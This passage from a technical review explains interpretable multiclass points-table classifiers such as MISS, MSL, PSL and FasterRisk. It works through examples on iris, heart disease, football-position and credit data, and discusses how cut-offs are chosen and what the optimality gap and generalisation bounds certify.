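MISS uses three techniques from RiskSLIM to speed up the search. The first converts fractional solutions into integer points tables. It tries rounding each fractional entry up and down, keeps the single change that gives the lowest objective, and repeats this for the remaining entries. Unlike plain rounding, this allows later choices to compensate for earlier ones.

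A polishing step improves every whole-number table the solver finds. It tries changing each entry to every other permitted value, makes the change that helps most, and repeats until no single-entry change helps. Finding better tables earlier lets the solver discard more regions of the search.

Bound tightening uses the fact that the objective is the sum of the loss and the penalty. Suppose the best table found so far has an objective of 0.600 and no table can have a loss below 0.590. With a C₀ of 0.002, an optimal table can then have at most five rows, so the solver can ignore longer ones. With the C₀ of one millionth that MISS uses, the limit would be 10,000 rows. In MISS, the technique can therefore do little more than use better bounds on the loss to tighten those on the objective, and vice versa.

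Grzeszczyk and colleagues reduce the number of candidate features with their own method, Recursive Feature Aggregation. They train a one-row MISS table, save the feature it uses, and repeat with the remaining features. After 15 rounds, the main search chooses the features for its five rows from the 15 saved. With 30 binary features at the start, this reduces the number of possible sets of five from 142,506 to 3,003.

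The method evaluates each feature on its own, in a one-row table, so it can select two features that carry nearly the same information and can leave out a feature that helps only in combination with another.

The customer segmentation data, with four unordered classes, show how much these additions help. Grzeszczyk and colleagues report averages over five splits into training and test data:

| Version of MISS | AUC on test data | Optimality gap |
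|---|---|---|
| Basic search | 0.726 | 0.40 |
| With rounding, polishing and bound tightening | 0.731 | 0.40 |
| With feature selection as well | 0.741 | 0.17 |

The first three techniques raised AUC by 0.005, which is less than the standard deviation between splits (0.009). Feature selection improved AUC more clearly and accounted for the whole reduction in the gap. But the last gap is for an easier problem than the other two. It compares the table only with the best one that uses the 15 selected features, and a better table might use a feature that the selection dropped.

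### The iris table worked through

The simplest published MISS table sorts iris flowers from a classic dataset into three species, with 50 flowers of each. It uses only three of the five possible rows.

| Binary feature | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length below 5.4 cm | 1 | −2 | 1 |
| Petal length 4.8 cm or more | −5 | 0 | 5 |
| Petal width from 0.8 to under 1.75 cm | −5 | 5 | 2 |
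| Bias | 6 | 3 | 1 |

A flower with a petal width of 1.4 cm, a petal length of 4.5 cm and a sepal length of 6.0 cm meets only the petal width condition. Its scores are 6 − 5 = 1 for setosa, 3 + 5 = 8 for versicolor and 1 + 2 = 3 for virginica. The table predicts versicolor, with a softmax probability of 99.2%.

A second flower has the same sepal length, but its petals are 5.0 cm long and 1.7 cm wide. The width condition is still true and the length condition is now true too, which subtracts 5 points from setosa and adds 5 to virginica. The scores are −4 for setosa and 8 for both versicolor and virginica. The two tied classes each have a probability of 50%, and the highest-score rule does not determine which to predict.

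Three binary features allow only eight combinations, so the whole model fits in a short lookup table:

| True conditions | Setosa | Versicolor | Virginica | Prediction | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 3 | 1 | setosa | 95% |
| Short sepal | 7 | 1 | 2 | setosa | 99% |
| Long petal | 1 | 3 | 6 | virginica | 95% |
| Medium-width petal | 1 | 8 | 3 | versicolor | 99% |
| Short sepal, long petal | 2 | 1 | 7 | virginica | 99% |
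| Short sepal, medium-width petal | 2 | 6 | 4 | versicolor | 87% |
| Long petal, medium-width petal | −4 | 8 | 8 | tie | 50% each |
| All three | −3 | 6 | 9 | virginica | 95% |

Grzeszczyk and colleagues suggest such a lookup table to spare users the softmax calculation, but worry that it would have too many entries. A points table with five rows needs at most 32 entries, which fit on a page, but one with ten rows could need 1,024.

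The first line of the lookup table also shows a weakness, because very different flowers can meet none of the conditions and they all get the same scores. A petal width of 1.8 cm fails the width condition just as a width of 0.2 cm does. A flower with petals 4.7 cm long and 1.8 cm wide, and a sepal length of 6.0 cm, meets no condition, so the table classifies it as setosa with 95% confidence, although every setosa in the data has petals shorter than 2 cm.

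### Rows that look different and carry the same evidence

Adding the same number *c* to every entry of a row changes no predictions, because every class score then rises by *c* for cases with the feature, and the common factor cancels:

$$\frac{e^{s_k+c}}{\sum_j e^{s_j+c}}=\frac{e^{c}\,e^{s_k}}{e^{c}\sum_j e^{s_j}}=\frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

The same argument applies to the biases.

Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018), in *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, proved this for a broader family of models, in which each feature contributes a curve for each class instead of fixed points. They drew six versions of one three-class model that all make identical predictions, even though the curves all rise in one version and all fall in another.

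The two five-row heart disease tables in Grzeszczyk and colleagues' paper show how misleading this can be. They separate no disease, moderate disease and severe disease, which are ordered classes, but MISS treats them as unordered. Each cell below gives the points for none, moderate and severe in that order, first as printed and then shifted so that "none" gets zero.

| Feature | Table 1 | Table 1, shifted | Table 2 | Table 2, shifted |
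|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chest pain | −4, −2, −1 | 0, 2, 3 | −1, 1, 2 | 0, 2, 3 |
| Reversible defect on heart scan | 2, 4, 5 | 0, 2, 3 | −2, 0, 1 | 0, 2, 3 |
| No major vessel coloured on X-ray | 2, 0, −1 | 0, −2, −3 | −2, −4, −5 | 0, −2, −3 |
| Small ECG change after exercise | 2, 1, 0 | 0, −1, −2 | 5, 4, 3 | 0, −1, −2 |
| Normal resting ECG | 2, 1, 0 | 0, −1, −2 | not used | |
| Upward slope on exercise ECG | not used | | 0, −1, −2 | 0, −1, −2 |
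| Bias | −14, −13, −13 | 0, 1, 1 | −10, −9, −9 | 0, 1, 1 |

In the first table, the rows for no chest pain and for a reversible defect are both equivalent to (0, 2, 3), so they change every patient's probabilities in exactly the same way. But their printed points have opposite signs throughout, so a reader would probably conclude that one counts against heart disease and the other for it. A reversible defect and the absence of coloured vessels, by contrast, both give 2 points to "none", even though the first is evidence for disease and the second is evidence against it.

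In the second comparison, the two tables as printed have hardly a number in common, but after the shift they match on the biases and on every row they share. They differ only in one feature and in the cutoff for a small ECG change (below 2.2 in the first table and below 2.0 in the second). Grzeszczyk and colleagues warn that points can vary with the computer or the time limit, but at least here, much of the apparent variation has no effect on predictions.

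The shifted rows also run steadily up or down from no disease to severe disease, although MISS was trained without information about the order of the classes. That fits the idea that a single score suits grades of one disease. The large negative biases in the printed version make it hard to see how little the starting points differ. Grzeszczyk and colleagues propose a future version in which all classes have the same bias. By the same argument, that would be equivalent to having no bias.

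Some rows in published tables cannot affect a prediction because they give every class the same points. When Grzeszczyk and colleagues allowed up to ten rows for the customer data, MISS produced a table of nine. One row gives −5 points to all four segments if the customer has never married, and another gives 4 to all four if the customer is not a graduate. Deleting these two rows would lower the objective by two millionths, so the table is not quite optimal. The polishing step cannot remove such a row because it changes one entry at a time, and changing (4, 4, 4, 4) to (0, 4, 4, 4) alters the predictions.

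#### How far a zero column helps

Fixing one column at zero would remove this redundancy. There would be only one way to write each row's evidence, and rows that have no effect would be all zeros. The search would probably be faster too. A row with three columns of points from −5 to 5 can take 1,331 forms, but only 331 of them represent different evidence. With five rows, each distinct table has about a thousand equivalent versions on average. Ustun and Rudin found that redundant features slow RiskSLIM by creating many equally good solutions, and redundant points should have a similar effect.

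The drawback is larger numbers. The iris row for long petals, (−5, 0, 5), would become (0, 5, 10), so the developer would have to allow points up to 10 in the other columns or choose from fewer tables.

A zero column makes comparisons with that class easy to read. In the heart table, a reversible defect multiplies the odds of moderate disease against none by *e*², or about 7.4, and the odds of severe disease against none by *e*³, or about 20. But a positive number still does not mean that a class becomes more likely. For a patient with none of the five features in the first table, the probabilities are:

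| | None | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without a reversible defect | 16% | 42% | 42% |
| With a reversible defect | 1% | 27% | 72% |

The defect adds 2 points to moderate disease in the shifted version and 4 in the printed one, but moderate disease becomes less likely because severe disease gets more points. When a feature is present, the class with the most points in that feature's row always becomes more likely and the class with the fewest becomes less likely. Whether the classes in between become more or less likely depends on the patient's other features. Zhang and colleagues prove a more general version of this rule, in which the order of the points within a row matches the order of the proportional changes in probability.

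They also show that the problem can mislead experts. They trained a model on nearly four million American births from 2011, with one class for surviving infants, ten for the leading causes of death and one for all other causes. With "alive" fixed at zero, the curves made low birthweight appear to raise the risk of death from almost every cause, but the model actually predicted that the smallest babies were less likely to die in accidents. A medical expert found the plots misleading and asked why the causes did not differ more.

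Zhang and colleagues shift each feature's curves until every curve moves in the same direction as the average predicted probability of its class, which leaves the model's predictions unchanged. Doing this exactly for a points table would usually require fractions, but a whole-number shift can come close. Writing the row for a reversible defect as (−2, 0, 1) shows that "none" becomes less likely and "severe" more likely, and the zero is a reasonable sign that "moderate" can go either way.

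Neither kind of shift removes every ambiguity. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) describes a more general problem. Only the sum of a model's terms can be checked against data, so different sets of terms can fit equally well. The nine-row customer table, for example, has separate rows for graduates and non-graduates. Adding a point for segment A to both rows and subtracting one from A's bias would leave the scores unchanged for every customer whose education is on record. A developer can prevent this by allowing only one of the two rows.

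### What the optimality gap certifies

When the solver stops, it has the objective of the best table it found, $V^{\max}$, and a lower bound that no permitted table can beat, $V^{\min}$. The optimality gap is

$$\varepsilon = 1-\frac{V^{\min}}{V^{\max}}.$$

If a table has a training objective of 1.20 and a gap of 0.17, no permitted table can have an objective below 0.83 × 1.20, or about 1.00. A gap of zero proves that no permitted table has a lower objective. With a larger gap, a better table may exist, or the solver may have found the best one without proving it. On the synthetic dataset described above, RiskSLIM found a good scorecard long before it could prove how good it was.

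A small gap is most useful for deciding whether requirements are too strict. Ustun and Rudin helped to build a two-class scorecard that predicts seizures in intensive care patients, using 5,427 brainwave recordings from 41 hospitals. The doctors wanted at most four features and imposed several other rules, such as which brainwave patterns could appear together. RiskSLIM found the provably best scorecard within 20 minutes, with an AUC of 0.801 in cross-validation. The best scorecard they could make by rounding regression models reached 0.745, and someone who had tried only rounding might have blamed the doctors' rules for the lower AUC.

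The doctors could also see how much a fifth feature helped, because each scorecard was proven to be the best of its kind. The feature raised the AUC to 0.816, which they decided was not enough to justify the extra time needed to check it.

MISS rarely provides such a strong guarantee. After 90 minutes, its average gaps on the five multiclass datasets were 0.14 for irises, 0.17 for customers, 0.22 for pulmonary hypertension, 0.32 for heart disease and 0.86 for wines. With a limit of five features, RiskSLIM closed the gap within 20 minutes on two of Ustun and Rudin's six two-class datasets, and its largest gap was 0.28. The datasets differ, so the number of classes may not be the only reason for the difference in gaps.

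A table with a large gap can still perform well. The wine tables had an AUC of 0.97 on test data despite their gap of 0.86, while the pulmonary hypertension tables had a much smaller gap and an AUC of only 0.69. This is partly because the gap is relative to the loss. When classes are easy to separate, the loss is close to zero, so even a small difference between the loss and its lower bound is a large fraction of the loss. A loss of 0.05 with a lower bound of 0.007 gives a gap of 0.86.

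### From a gap of 0.17 to an AUC of 0.78

Grzeszczyk and colleagues write that a MISS table with an AUC of 0.78 might exist, because the customer tables have an AUC of 0.74 and a gap of 0.17. They apparently treat the distance from a perfect AUC, 0.26, as if it were the loss. Reducing that distance by 17% gives 0.216, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.784.

The gap does not support this calculation, because it limits cross-entropy, and a given change in cross-entropy does not correspond to a fixed change in AUC. In a two-class scorecard, doubling all the points and the bias can change the loss greatly but leaves the ranking of cases, and so the AUC, unchanged. On Ustun and Rudin's data on released prisoners, a scorecard made by rescaling and rounding had a training loss of 1.437 and a cross-validated AUC of 0.692. RiskSLIM reduced the loss by 58%, to 0.609. The same calculation would predict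 an AUC of 0.87, but the actual figure was 0.699.

The calculation also mixes training and held-out data. The gap applies to the training set, in which Grzeszczyk and colleagues had randomly duplicated cases from the smaller classes to balance the numbers. The AUC of 0.74 comes from customers held out of training. A table with a lower training loss may fit the quirks of the training customers better and do no better on new ones, so 0.78 is neither a likely result nor an upper limit.

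It looks optimistic given other results on the same customers, where logistic regression reached 0.77 and the best black boxes reached 0.79. A five-row table of small whole numbers would have to beat logistic regression and nearly match the best black boxes. To certify a limit on AUC, the program would have to optimise AUC itself or something mathematically tied to it. *Buffered AUC maximization for scoring systems via mixed-integer optimization* does this for two classes, though even then a certificate would cover only the training data.

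Grzeszczyk and colleagues draw a sounder conclusion from the same gap. They suggest that the limits on the table may be too strict for the customer data and that relaxing them may help. *RegScore* (2025), a later method that predicts a number instead of a class, relaxes one of these limits by allowing fractional points. Its test case is again pulmonary hypertension, which doctors define by a threshold on a measured pressure. The paper reports that predicting the pressure works considerably better in this case than learning the classes directly.

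The gap does not measure how good the binary features are. Those features and their cut-offs, such as 1.75 cm, are set before MISS runs, so even a gap of zero would only mean that the table is the best one for those cut-offs.

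## Faster learning methods and the choice of cut-offs

MISS often runs out of time before it can prove that its table is the best. Other methods skip this proof and look for a good table quickly. Of those in this section, only the Multi-class Scoring List (MSL) handles several unordered classes directly. The rest are two-class methods, though many of their steps would also work with more columns.

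### A table built one row at a time

Heid and colleagues presented MSL in 2025. It produces the same kind of points table as MISS, with shared rows, one column per class and softmax probabilities, but the order of the rows matters. A user checks the features from the top and can stop and predict after any row, which is useful when some features take time or money to obtain.

The learning algorithm is greedy, meaning that it makes the best choice available at each step and never revises it:

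1. Try every combination of biases and keep the one with the lowest cross-entropy loss on the training data.
2. Try every unused feature with every combination of points, and add the row that gives the lowest loss.
3. Repeat step 2 until no features are left.

With |S| permitted point values, *C* classes and *K* features, the number of tables to evaluate is

$$|S|^C + \frac{K(K+1)}{2}\,|S|^C .$$

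The first term counts the combinations of biases. The second counts the rows the algorithm tries, with *K* features to try the first time, *K* − 1 the second time, and so on. With seven point values (−3 to 3), four classes and 11 features, there are 7⁴ = 2,401 combinations for each feature, and the total is 2,401 + 66 × 2,401 = 160,867. There are about 10⁴⁸ possible lists, too many to search exhaustively.

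The amount of computation grows slowly with the number of features but very quickly with the number of classes. Doubling the features to 22 raises the count to about 610,000, while going from four classes to ten raises it to 19 billion. More than half of the work is redundant, because adding the same number to every column of a row changes no predictions. Only 1,105 of the 2,401 combinations differ in their effect on predictions, and an implementation could skip the rest.

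Heid and colleagues offer an optional penalty on the squares of the points to keep the numbers small. Among rows that carry the same evidence, the penalty is also lowest for the one whose points are closest to zero overall. This removes most of the ambiguity that makes MISS tables hard to compare.

The greedy algorithm's main weakness is that it chooses the points in the first row as if there were no other rows. In return, a feature's points stay the same wherever the user stops. MISS would need a separate table for each number of features, and its three-row and four-row tables might have no row in common.

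### Sorting footballers by position

Heid and colleagues illustrate MSL with a table that predicts a professional footballer's position from career statistics:

| Binary feature | Forward | Midfielder | Defender | Goalkeeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| More than 0.55 shots a match | 2 | 2 | 0 | −3 |
| More than 78.8 minutes played a match | −3 | −1 | 2 | 3 |
| Pass success above 74.5% | −1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
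| More than 0.65 aerial duels won a match | 2 | 0 | 1 | −3 |
| Taller than 183.5 cm | −1 | −1 | −1 | 2 |

Two made-up players serve as an example. The first shoots often, plays long matches and passes accurately, but wins few aerial duels and is short. The second is a typical goalkeeper who rarely shoots, plays long matches, often kicks the ball far upfield and loses it, wins few aerial duels and is tall. The scores below are in the order forward, midfielder, defender, goalkeeper.

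| Last row checked | First player | Most likely position | Second player | Most likely position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0, 1, 1, 0 | midfielder or defender, 37% each | 0, 1, 1, 0 | midfielder or defender, 37% each |
| Shots | 2, 3, 1, −3 | midfielder, 66% | 0, 1, 1, 0 | midfielder or defender, 37% each |
| Minutes | −1, 2, 3, 0 | defender, 70% | −3, 0, 3, 3 | defender or goalkeeper, 49% each |
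| Passes | −2, 3, 4, −1 | defender, 73% | −3, 0, 3, 3 | defender or goalkeeper, 49% each |
| Duels | −2, 3, 4, −1 | defender, 73% | −3, 0, 3, 3 | defender or goalkeeper, 49% each |
| Height | −2, 3, 4, −1 | defender, 73% | −4, −1, 2, 5 | goalkeeper, 95% |

A user who stopped after the first feature would call the first player a midfielder, but reading one more row would change the answer to defender. The probabilities are meant to show the user that an early answer may change. A user who wanted to be 90% sure would still have no answer for this player after reading the whole table. When classes tie, MSL returns all of them, and a person can use other knowledge to choose.

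The second player shows a weakness in how MSL handles a "no". Rarely shooting is a strong sign that a player is a goalkeeper, but the algorithm fixes the biases before it adds any rows, and an absent feature adds no points. The player's chance of being a goalkeeper therefore stays at 13% after the first feature, when it should rise. A developer could add "0.55 shots a match or fewer" as a separate feature, but this would make the table longer.

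### The two-class list that came first

MSL extends the probabilistic scoring list (PSL), a two-class method with a single column of points. *Probabilistic scoring lists for interpretable machine learning* (Hanselle, Heid and colleagues, 2025) gives this illustration. The features are renamed A to D here, in the order the user checks them, and the percentages are the probability of "yes" for each total.

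| Last feature checked | Points | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 30% | | | | |
| A | 1 | | | 20% | 40% | | | |
| B | −2 | 10% | 20% | 50% | 60% | | | |
| C | 1 | 10% | 20% | 60% | 70% | 90% | | |
| D | 2 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 60% | 70% | 90% | 90% |

For a case with A and C but not B, the probability rises from 30% to 40%, 60% and then 90%, and the user might stop there. If the user continued and found D absent, the total would stay at 2 but the probability would fall to 70%. Unlike MSL, PSL re-estimates the probabilities at every stage, so a "no" counts as evidence.

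PSL's algorithm is also greedy. At each stage it adds the feature and points with the lowest expected entropy,

$$E=\sum_{T}\frac{N_T}{N}\,H(q_T), \qquad H(q)=-q\log q-(1-q)\log(1-q),$$

where $N_T$ is the number of training cases with total *T*, out of *N*, and $q_T$ is the share of them that are "yes". Entropy is zero when the answer is certain and highest when $q_T$ is 50%. If feature A above is present in half of the cases, it reduces the expected entropy from 0.881 to 0.846 (with logarithms to base 2), because the average of H(20%) and H(40%) is slightly lower than H(30%). When the predicted probabilities equal the observed shares, expected entropy is the same as the training cross-entropy, so PSL and MSL pursue nearly the same goal.

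A higher total should never mean a lower probability, but the observed shares of "yes" cases can break this rule by chance. PSL corrects them with isotonic regression, which merges neighbouring totals whose shares are in the wrong order. If 10 of 20 cases with a total of 1 are "yes" but only 8 of 20 with a total of 2, both totals get a probability of 18 out of 40, or 45%.

Hanselle and colleagues compared the greedy search with the best possible results, using data from 1,199 patients with chest pain, 135 of whom had coronary heart disease. With only ten features and three point values, they could calculate every possible list. The greedy list was close to the best at each stage, and its first five features were the same five used in the Marburg Heart Score, which doctors already use. On a breast cancer dataset of only 116 people, the greedy list was clearly not the best at every stage, although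 there may be no single list that is.

Longer lists have more possible totals, so each total has fewer training cases. In the chest pain data, once the list had six features, the 95% confidence interval for every total extended to 50% or below, so no total supported a confident diagnosis of heart disease. The problem would be worse with several classes, because a lookup table would need an entry for every combination of class totals. MSL avoids the need for such a table by calculating probabilities with softmax.

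Unlike MSL, PSL also excludes zero as a point value, so every feature it adds must affect the score. On California house prices, its predictions got worse after the fifth feature. Hanselle and colleagues suggest that the later features should have had a weight much smaller than one point.

### FasterRisk

*FasterRisk* (Liu, Zhong and colleagues, 2022) starts from decimal weights and converts them to whole numbers at the end. People traditionally made scorecards this way, but FasterRisk does each step much more carefully. It handles two classes and minimises the same logistic loss as RiskSLIM.

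FasterRisk first uses a beam search to find a good model with few features and decimal weights between −5 and 5. It keeps the ten best models of each size and tries to extend all of them, whereas a greedy search would keep and extend only one. For each feature not yet in a model, it quickly estimates the best weight while holding the others fixed. It then refits all the weights for the ten most promising additions. The search can still miss the best model if none of the smaller models it keeps leads to it.

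Next, FasterRisk looks for alternatives by swapping one feature for another and refitting. By default it keeps models whose loss is at most 30% above that of the first. These are a sample of the Rashomon set, the models that are almost as good as the best. For mammography data, Liu and colleagues show two five-row scorecards that share four features. The fifth is an oval shape in one and an age of 45 or over in the other, and their test AUCs are 0.853 and 0.859. A doctor could reasonably choose whichever makes more medical sense.

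The last step multiplies the weights by a number *m* before rounding them, and divides the total by the same number when calculating the probability:

$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\text{total}/m}},$$

where the total includes the bias. FasterRisk tries 20 values of *m*, up to the one that makes the largest weight 5, and keeps the one with the lowest loss after rounding. It rounds one weight at a time, choosing the weight and the direction that do the least harm given the rounding already done.

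The earlier example with weights of 0.4, 0.4 and −0.6 shows why *m* matters. Scaling the largest weight to 5 gave points of 3, 3 and −5, and the probability for a case with only feature X rose from 60% to 95%. Dividing the total by *m*, here 8.33, brings it back to 59%. A smaller multiplier, *m* = 5, avoids rounding error entirely because the points are 2, 2 and −3, exactly five times the original weights.

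RiskSLIM has no such multiplier, so each of its points multiplies the odds by *e*, or about 2.7. A feature that raises the odds by half has to get either no points or far too many. In the first mammography scorecard, the printed risks imply that a point multiplies the odds by only about 1.36. RiskSLIM's fixed multiplier helps explain how FasterRisk can beat it, even though RiskSLIM's solver can prove its answers optimal among scorecards with *m* = 1. For FasterRisk, Liu and colleagues prove a limit on how much rounding can increase the loss, but not that the final scorecard is the best possible.

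On six two-class datasets, FasterRisk had a higher AUC than RiskSLIM on both training and test data. It was also much faster. With a 15-minute limit, RiskSLIM could not finish scorecards with more than four features on the census income data, or with more than one feature on a set of credit applications.

To use FasterRisk for several classes, a developer trains one scorecard per class against the rest. Each scorecard has its own multiplier *m*, so totals are not comparable across scorecards, even when they include the biases. A total of 4 with *m* = 2 is stronger evidence than a total of 5 with *m* = 5, because the log-odds are 2 rather than 1.

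Most of the method would also work for a single multiclass points table. Cross-entropy is convex with any number of classes, so a beam search could add whole rows instead of single weights, and the search for alternatives could swap rows. One multiplier for the entire table would keep the columns comparable and let a point stand for weaker evidence than it can in MISS. The rounding step would need more work, because Liu and colleagues use the two-class loss to derive their measure of the damage from rounding.

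### New two-class methods in 2026

Four methods from 2026 each change a different part of the learning process: how the model grows, how it gets whole numbers, what it is trained to optimise, and where its features come from.

*Gradient Boosted Risk Scores* (Georgantas and Richiardi, 2026) builds a score by gradient boosting, which adds many small models, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. Each small model is a rule with one cut-off, such as "age 60 or over". The method adds together the weights of rules that use the same cut-off, so hundreds of rounds can still give a short table. On four two-class datasets, the scores averaged 17.0 rules, compared with 41.4 for AutoScore, and had slightly higher AUCs.

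However, the points are decimals. In a score for hospital admission with heart failure, being 70 or older is worth 1.6 points and smoking 1.1. Multiplying by ten would give whole numbers, but large ones. Boosting extends easily to several classes because it can calculate a separate error for each class. All classes would have to use the same cut-off in each round to keep a shared list of features.

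Cui, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Interpretable Point-Based Clinical Risk Scores via Direct Optimization*, use a greedy search to choose non-negative integer points that optimise a stated goal, instead of rounding regression coefficients. The goal can have jumps or several peaks, which would make an integer program very slow. They used the method on a large set of American health records to build a score for the risk of death after leaving hospital, based on patients' other illnesses.

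The greedy search would also work with several columns, but the ban on negative points would lose its meaning. In a two-class scorecard, the ban ensures that every listed feature raises the risk. In a multiclass table, a developer can make any row non-negative by adding the same number to each of its entries, which does not change the row's evidence for one class over another.

Chi and Birbil (2026), in *Learning an Interpretable Risk Scoring System for Maximizing Decision Net Benefit*, change the goal. Net benefit measures how useful a model is to someone who acts whenever the risk reaches a threshold *p*:

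$$\text{NB}(p)=\frac{TP}{N}-\frac{FP}{N}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

*TP* is the number of correct alarms and *FP* the number of false alarms among *N* cases. A lender who acts at a risk of 10% accepts up to nine false alarms for each default caught, so a false alarm counts one ninth as much as a correct one. If the model flags 100 of 1,000 borrowers and 30 of those 100 would default, the net benefit is 0.030 − 0.070/9, or about 0.022.

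Their integer program maximises a weighted sum of net benefits over several thresholds, typically ten. It chooses one set of points for all the thresholds and a separate cut-off on the total score for each. One scoring system, trained on data about 150,000 borrowers, gives 9 points for a past late payment, 1 for having eight or more credit lines and 1 for every 10% of available credit in use. It subtracts 2 for being 52 or older and 1 for having a real estate loan. A borrower of 40 with a late payment, nine credit lines, 60% of the credit in use and no real estate loan scores 16, which corresponds to a 26.8% risk of serious delinquency. Without the late payment, the total would be 7 and the risk 2.8%.

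Chi and Birbil optimised their method for net benefit, but on eight two-class datasets they found no statistically significant advantage in net benefit over any of the other methods. Their method was significantly better calibrated than two of them, a penalised logistic regression and the black box XGBoost. With only eight datasets, the tests could have missed small gains.

The program needs a 0-or-1 variable for every case at every threshold, which makes it slow on large datasets. Chi and Birbil therefore also offer simulated annealing, a search that makes random changes and sometimes accepts a worse model to avoid getting stuck. That search would work for a multiclass table, but the goal would be harder to adapt, because a single threshold cannot express how serious it is to mistake each class for each of the others. The developer would have to specify this.

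*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (Ruhrberg Estévez, Chiu and van der Schaar, 2026) describes AgentScore, in which a language model proposes the features. The other methods choose from features that somebody has already defined. AgentScore's features are rules, which can be thresholds, ranges, ratios, changes over time or short combinations of other rules. The language model is given descriptions of the variables and summary statistics, but no individual patient records.

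Ordinary code then discards rules that predict poorly alone or that flag nearly the same patients as a rule already kept. A second language model rejects rules that make no medical sense. A third assembles a short checklist, then revises it based on how well the checklist performs. Each rule is worth one point, and the program sets the final threshold from the data.

One such checklist predicts death in people with cystic fibrosis. It gives one point each for lung function at or below 50% of the predicted value, lung function at or below 30%, a drop of at least 15% from the best value in five years, and long courses of intravenous antibiotics. Two points mean high risk. Overlapping rules can have the same effect as a single rule worth more points. For example, a patient at 28% meets the first two rules and so is at high risk on lung function alone.

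AgentScore had an average AUC of 0.71 across eight two-class hospital tasks, compared with 0.68 for FasterRisk and 0.66 for RiskSLIM. Some of the advantage may come from the richer rules rather than the search. A language model working without the checks reached only 0.59.

AgentScore's rules are the easiest part of the four methods to reuse, because they are binary features that MISS or MSL could take as input. The screening would have to judge each rule by how well it identifies any one class, since a rule that identifies only a rare diagnosis may look weak on average.

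### How developers choose cut-offs

Most of these methods need binary features, so someone has to decide where to cut each numeric variable. Three common approaches can give different answers even for a tiny dataset:

| Test result | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 14 | 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease | no | no | no | no | no | yes | yes | yes |

Equally spaced quantiles divide the cases into groups of equal size. For two groups, the cut-off is the median, 4.5. AutoScore-Ordinal also uses quantiles, but spaces them unequally. Quantiles guarantee enough cases in each group but ignore the classes and any gaps in the data.

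K-means groups similar values into clusters. It assigns each value to the cluster with the nearest average, recalculates the averages, and repeats until nothing changes. Here the clusters are 1 to 6 and 14 to 16, with averages of 3.5 and 15, so the cut-off is halfway between the averages, at 9.25. K-means also ignores the classes, and extreme values can pull the cut-off far from where it is useful.

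An entropy-based split uses the classes to choose a cut-off. It tries each midpoint between neighbouring values and picks the one with the lowest expected entropy. A cut-off of 5.5 separates the sick from the healthy perfectly, so its expected entropy is zero, compared with 0.41 for the median and 0.49 for k-means. In a small dataset, however, the perfect cut-off may be a coincidence. The developer should choose the cut-off from the training cases only, or the test results will look too good.

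MSL makes entropy-based splits before the search starts. Hanselle and colleagues compared this with choosing each cut-off during the search, when PSL adds the feature. On two medical datasets, each with two classes, choosing cut-offs during the search gave lower expected entropy, and its advantage grew as the lists got longer. A cut-off chosen this way can take account of the features already in the list. It can also lie above every value in the data, which switches off a harmful feature. MSL could also choose cut-offs during the search, but trying ten for each of the 11 football features would raise the number of tables from 161,000 to about 1.6 million.

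Another option is to give the learning method many cut-offs for the same variable and have it select from them. FasterRisk generally works this way. Its second mammography scorecard gives 1 point for an age of 45 or over and 3 more for 60 or over, so a woman's age adds 0, 1 or 4 points. Each extra cut-off takes up a row of the scorecard, and having more candidates makes an exact search slower.

In 2022, Pajor, Żołnierek and colleagues described FD-RiskSLIM in *Effect of feature discretization on classification performance of explainable scoring-based machine learning*. The method tunes how it discretises the features along with RiskSLIM's other settings. They present it as an improvement on RiskSLIM, which normally takes the features as given. MISS also takes its features as given, so a developer could tune its cut-offs in the same way.

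Even a well-chosen cut-off creates a jump that probably does not exist in reality. Georgantas and Richiardi note that their heart failure score gives a 70-year-old twice the risk of a 69-year-old. They suggest smoothing such steps for variables like age, but keeping them where doctors recognise a real threshold.

### Features whose middle range marks a class

With two classes, a single cut-off on a feature often works because a higher value usually means a higher risk. With three or more unordered classes, one class may have low values, another middle values and a third high values. A single cut-off divides the cases into only two groups, so a table using only this feature could predict at most two of the three classes.

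A single cut-off works worst for a class concentrated in the middle of a variable's range. Suppose class B makes up 80% of the cases in the middle third of the range and 10% in each outer third, with equal numbers of cases in each third. A cut-off at the median leaves B with 33% of the cases on both sides, so the variable seems unrelated to B. Moving the cut-off to an edge of the middle third gives 10% on one side and 45% on the other, which is better but still far from 80%. Heid and colleagues warn about this problem, and MSL does not solve it because it uses only one cut-off per variable.

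The MISS table for irises instead uses a range of petal widths, from 0.8 to under 1.75 cm, which captures the middle species in one row. But the row treats widths below and above this range alike, which is why the table misclassified the flower with petals 1.8 cm wide as a setosa.

Two rows with one cut-off each can avoid the mistake. Suppose "0.8 cm or more" gives −5 points to setosa, 5 to versicolor and 2 to virginica, as the old row did, and "1.75 cm or more" gives them 0, −5 and 3. Flowers in the middle range keep their old scores. Those with wider petals now get −5, 0 and 5 points from the two rows together. Adding the biases of 6, 3 and 1 gives the misclassified flower scores of 1, 3 and 6, so the table now correctly predicts virginica, but it has one more row.

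## What theory says about the cost of few features and small integers

Limiting a points table to a few rows and small whole numbers makes it less able to fit chance patterns in the training data, but also rules out some tables that would predict better. Theory bounds both effects, though many of the theorems apply only to problems with two classes.

### How far training error can mislead

Whole-number points within fixed limits allow only finitely many scorecards. In their work on SLIM, Ustun and Rudin use this to bound how much worse a scorecard can do on new cases than on training cases. If $\mathcal{L}$ is the set of permitted scorecards and *N* the number of training cases, then with probability at least 1 − δ every scorecard in the set satisfies

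$$\text{true error} \le \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln|\mathcal{L}| + \ln(1/\delta)}{2N}} .$$

The proof starts with one scorecard fixed before anyone sees the data. The chance that its training error is more than ε below its true error is at most $e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. The chance that this happens to at least one of the permitted scorecards is therefore at most $|\mathcal{L}|e^{-2N\varepsilon^2}$. Setting this bound equal to δ and solving for ε gives the margin. Ustun and Rudin state the result for two classes, but the proof uses only whether each prediction is right or wrong, so the result also holds for more than two.

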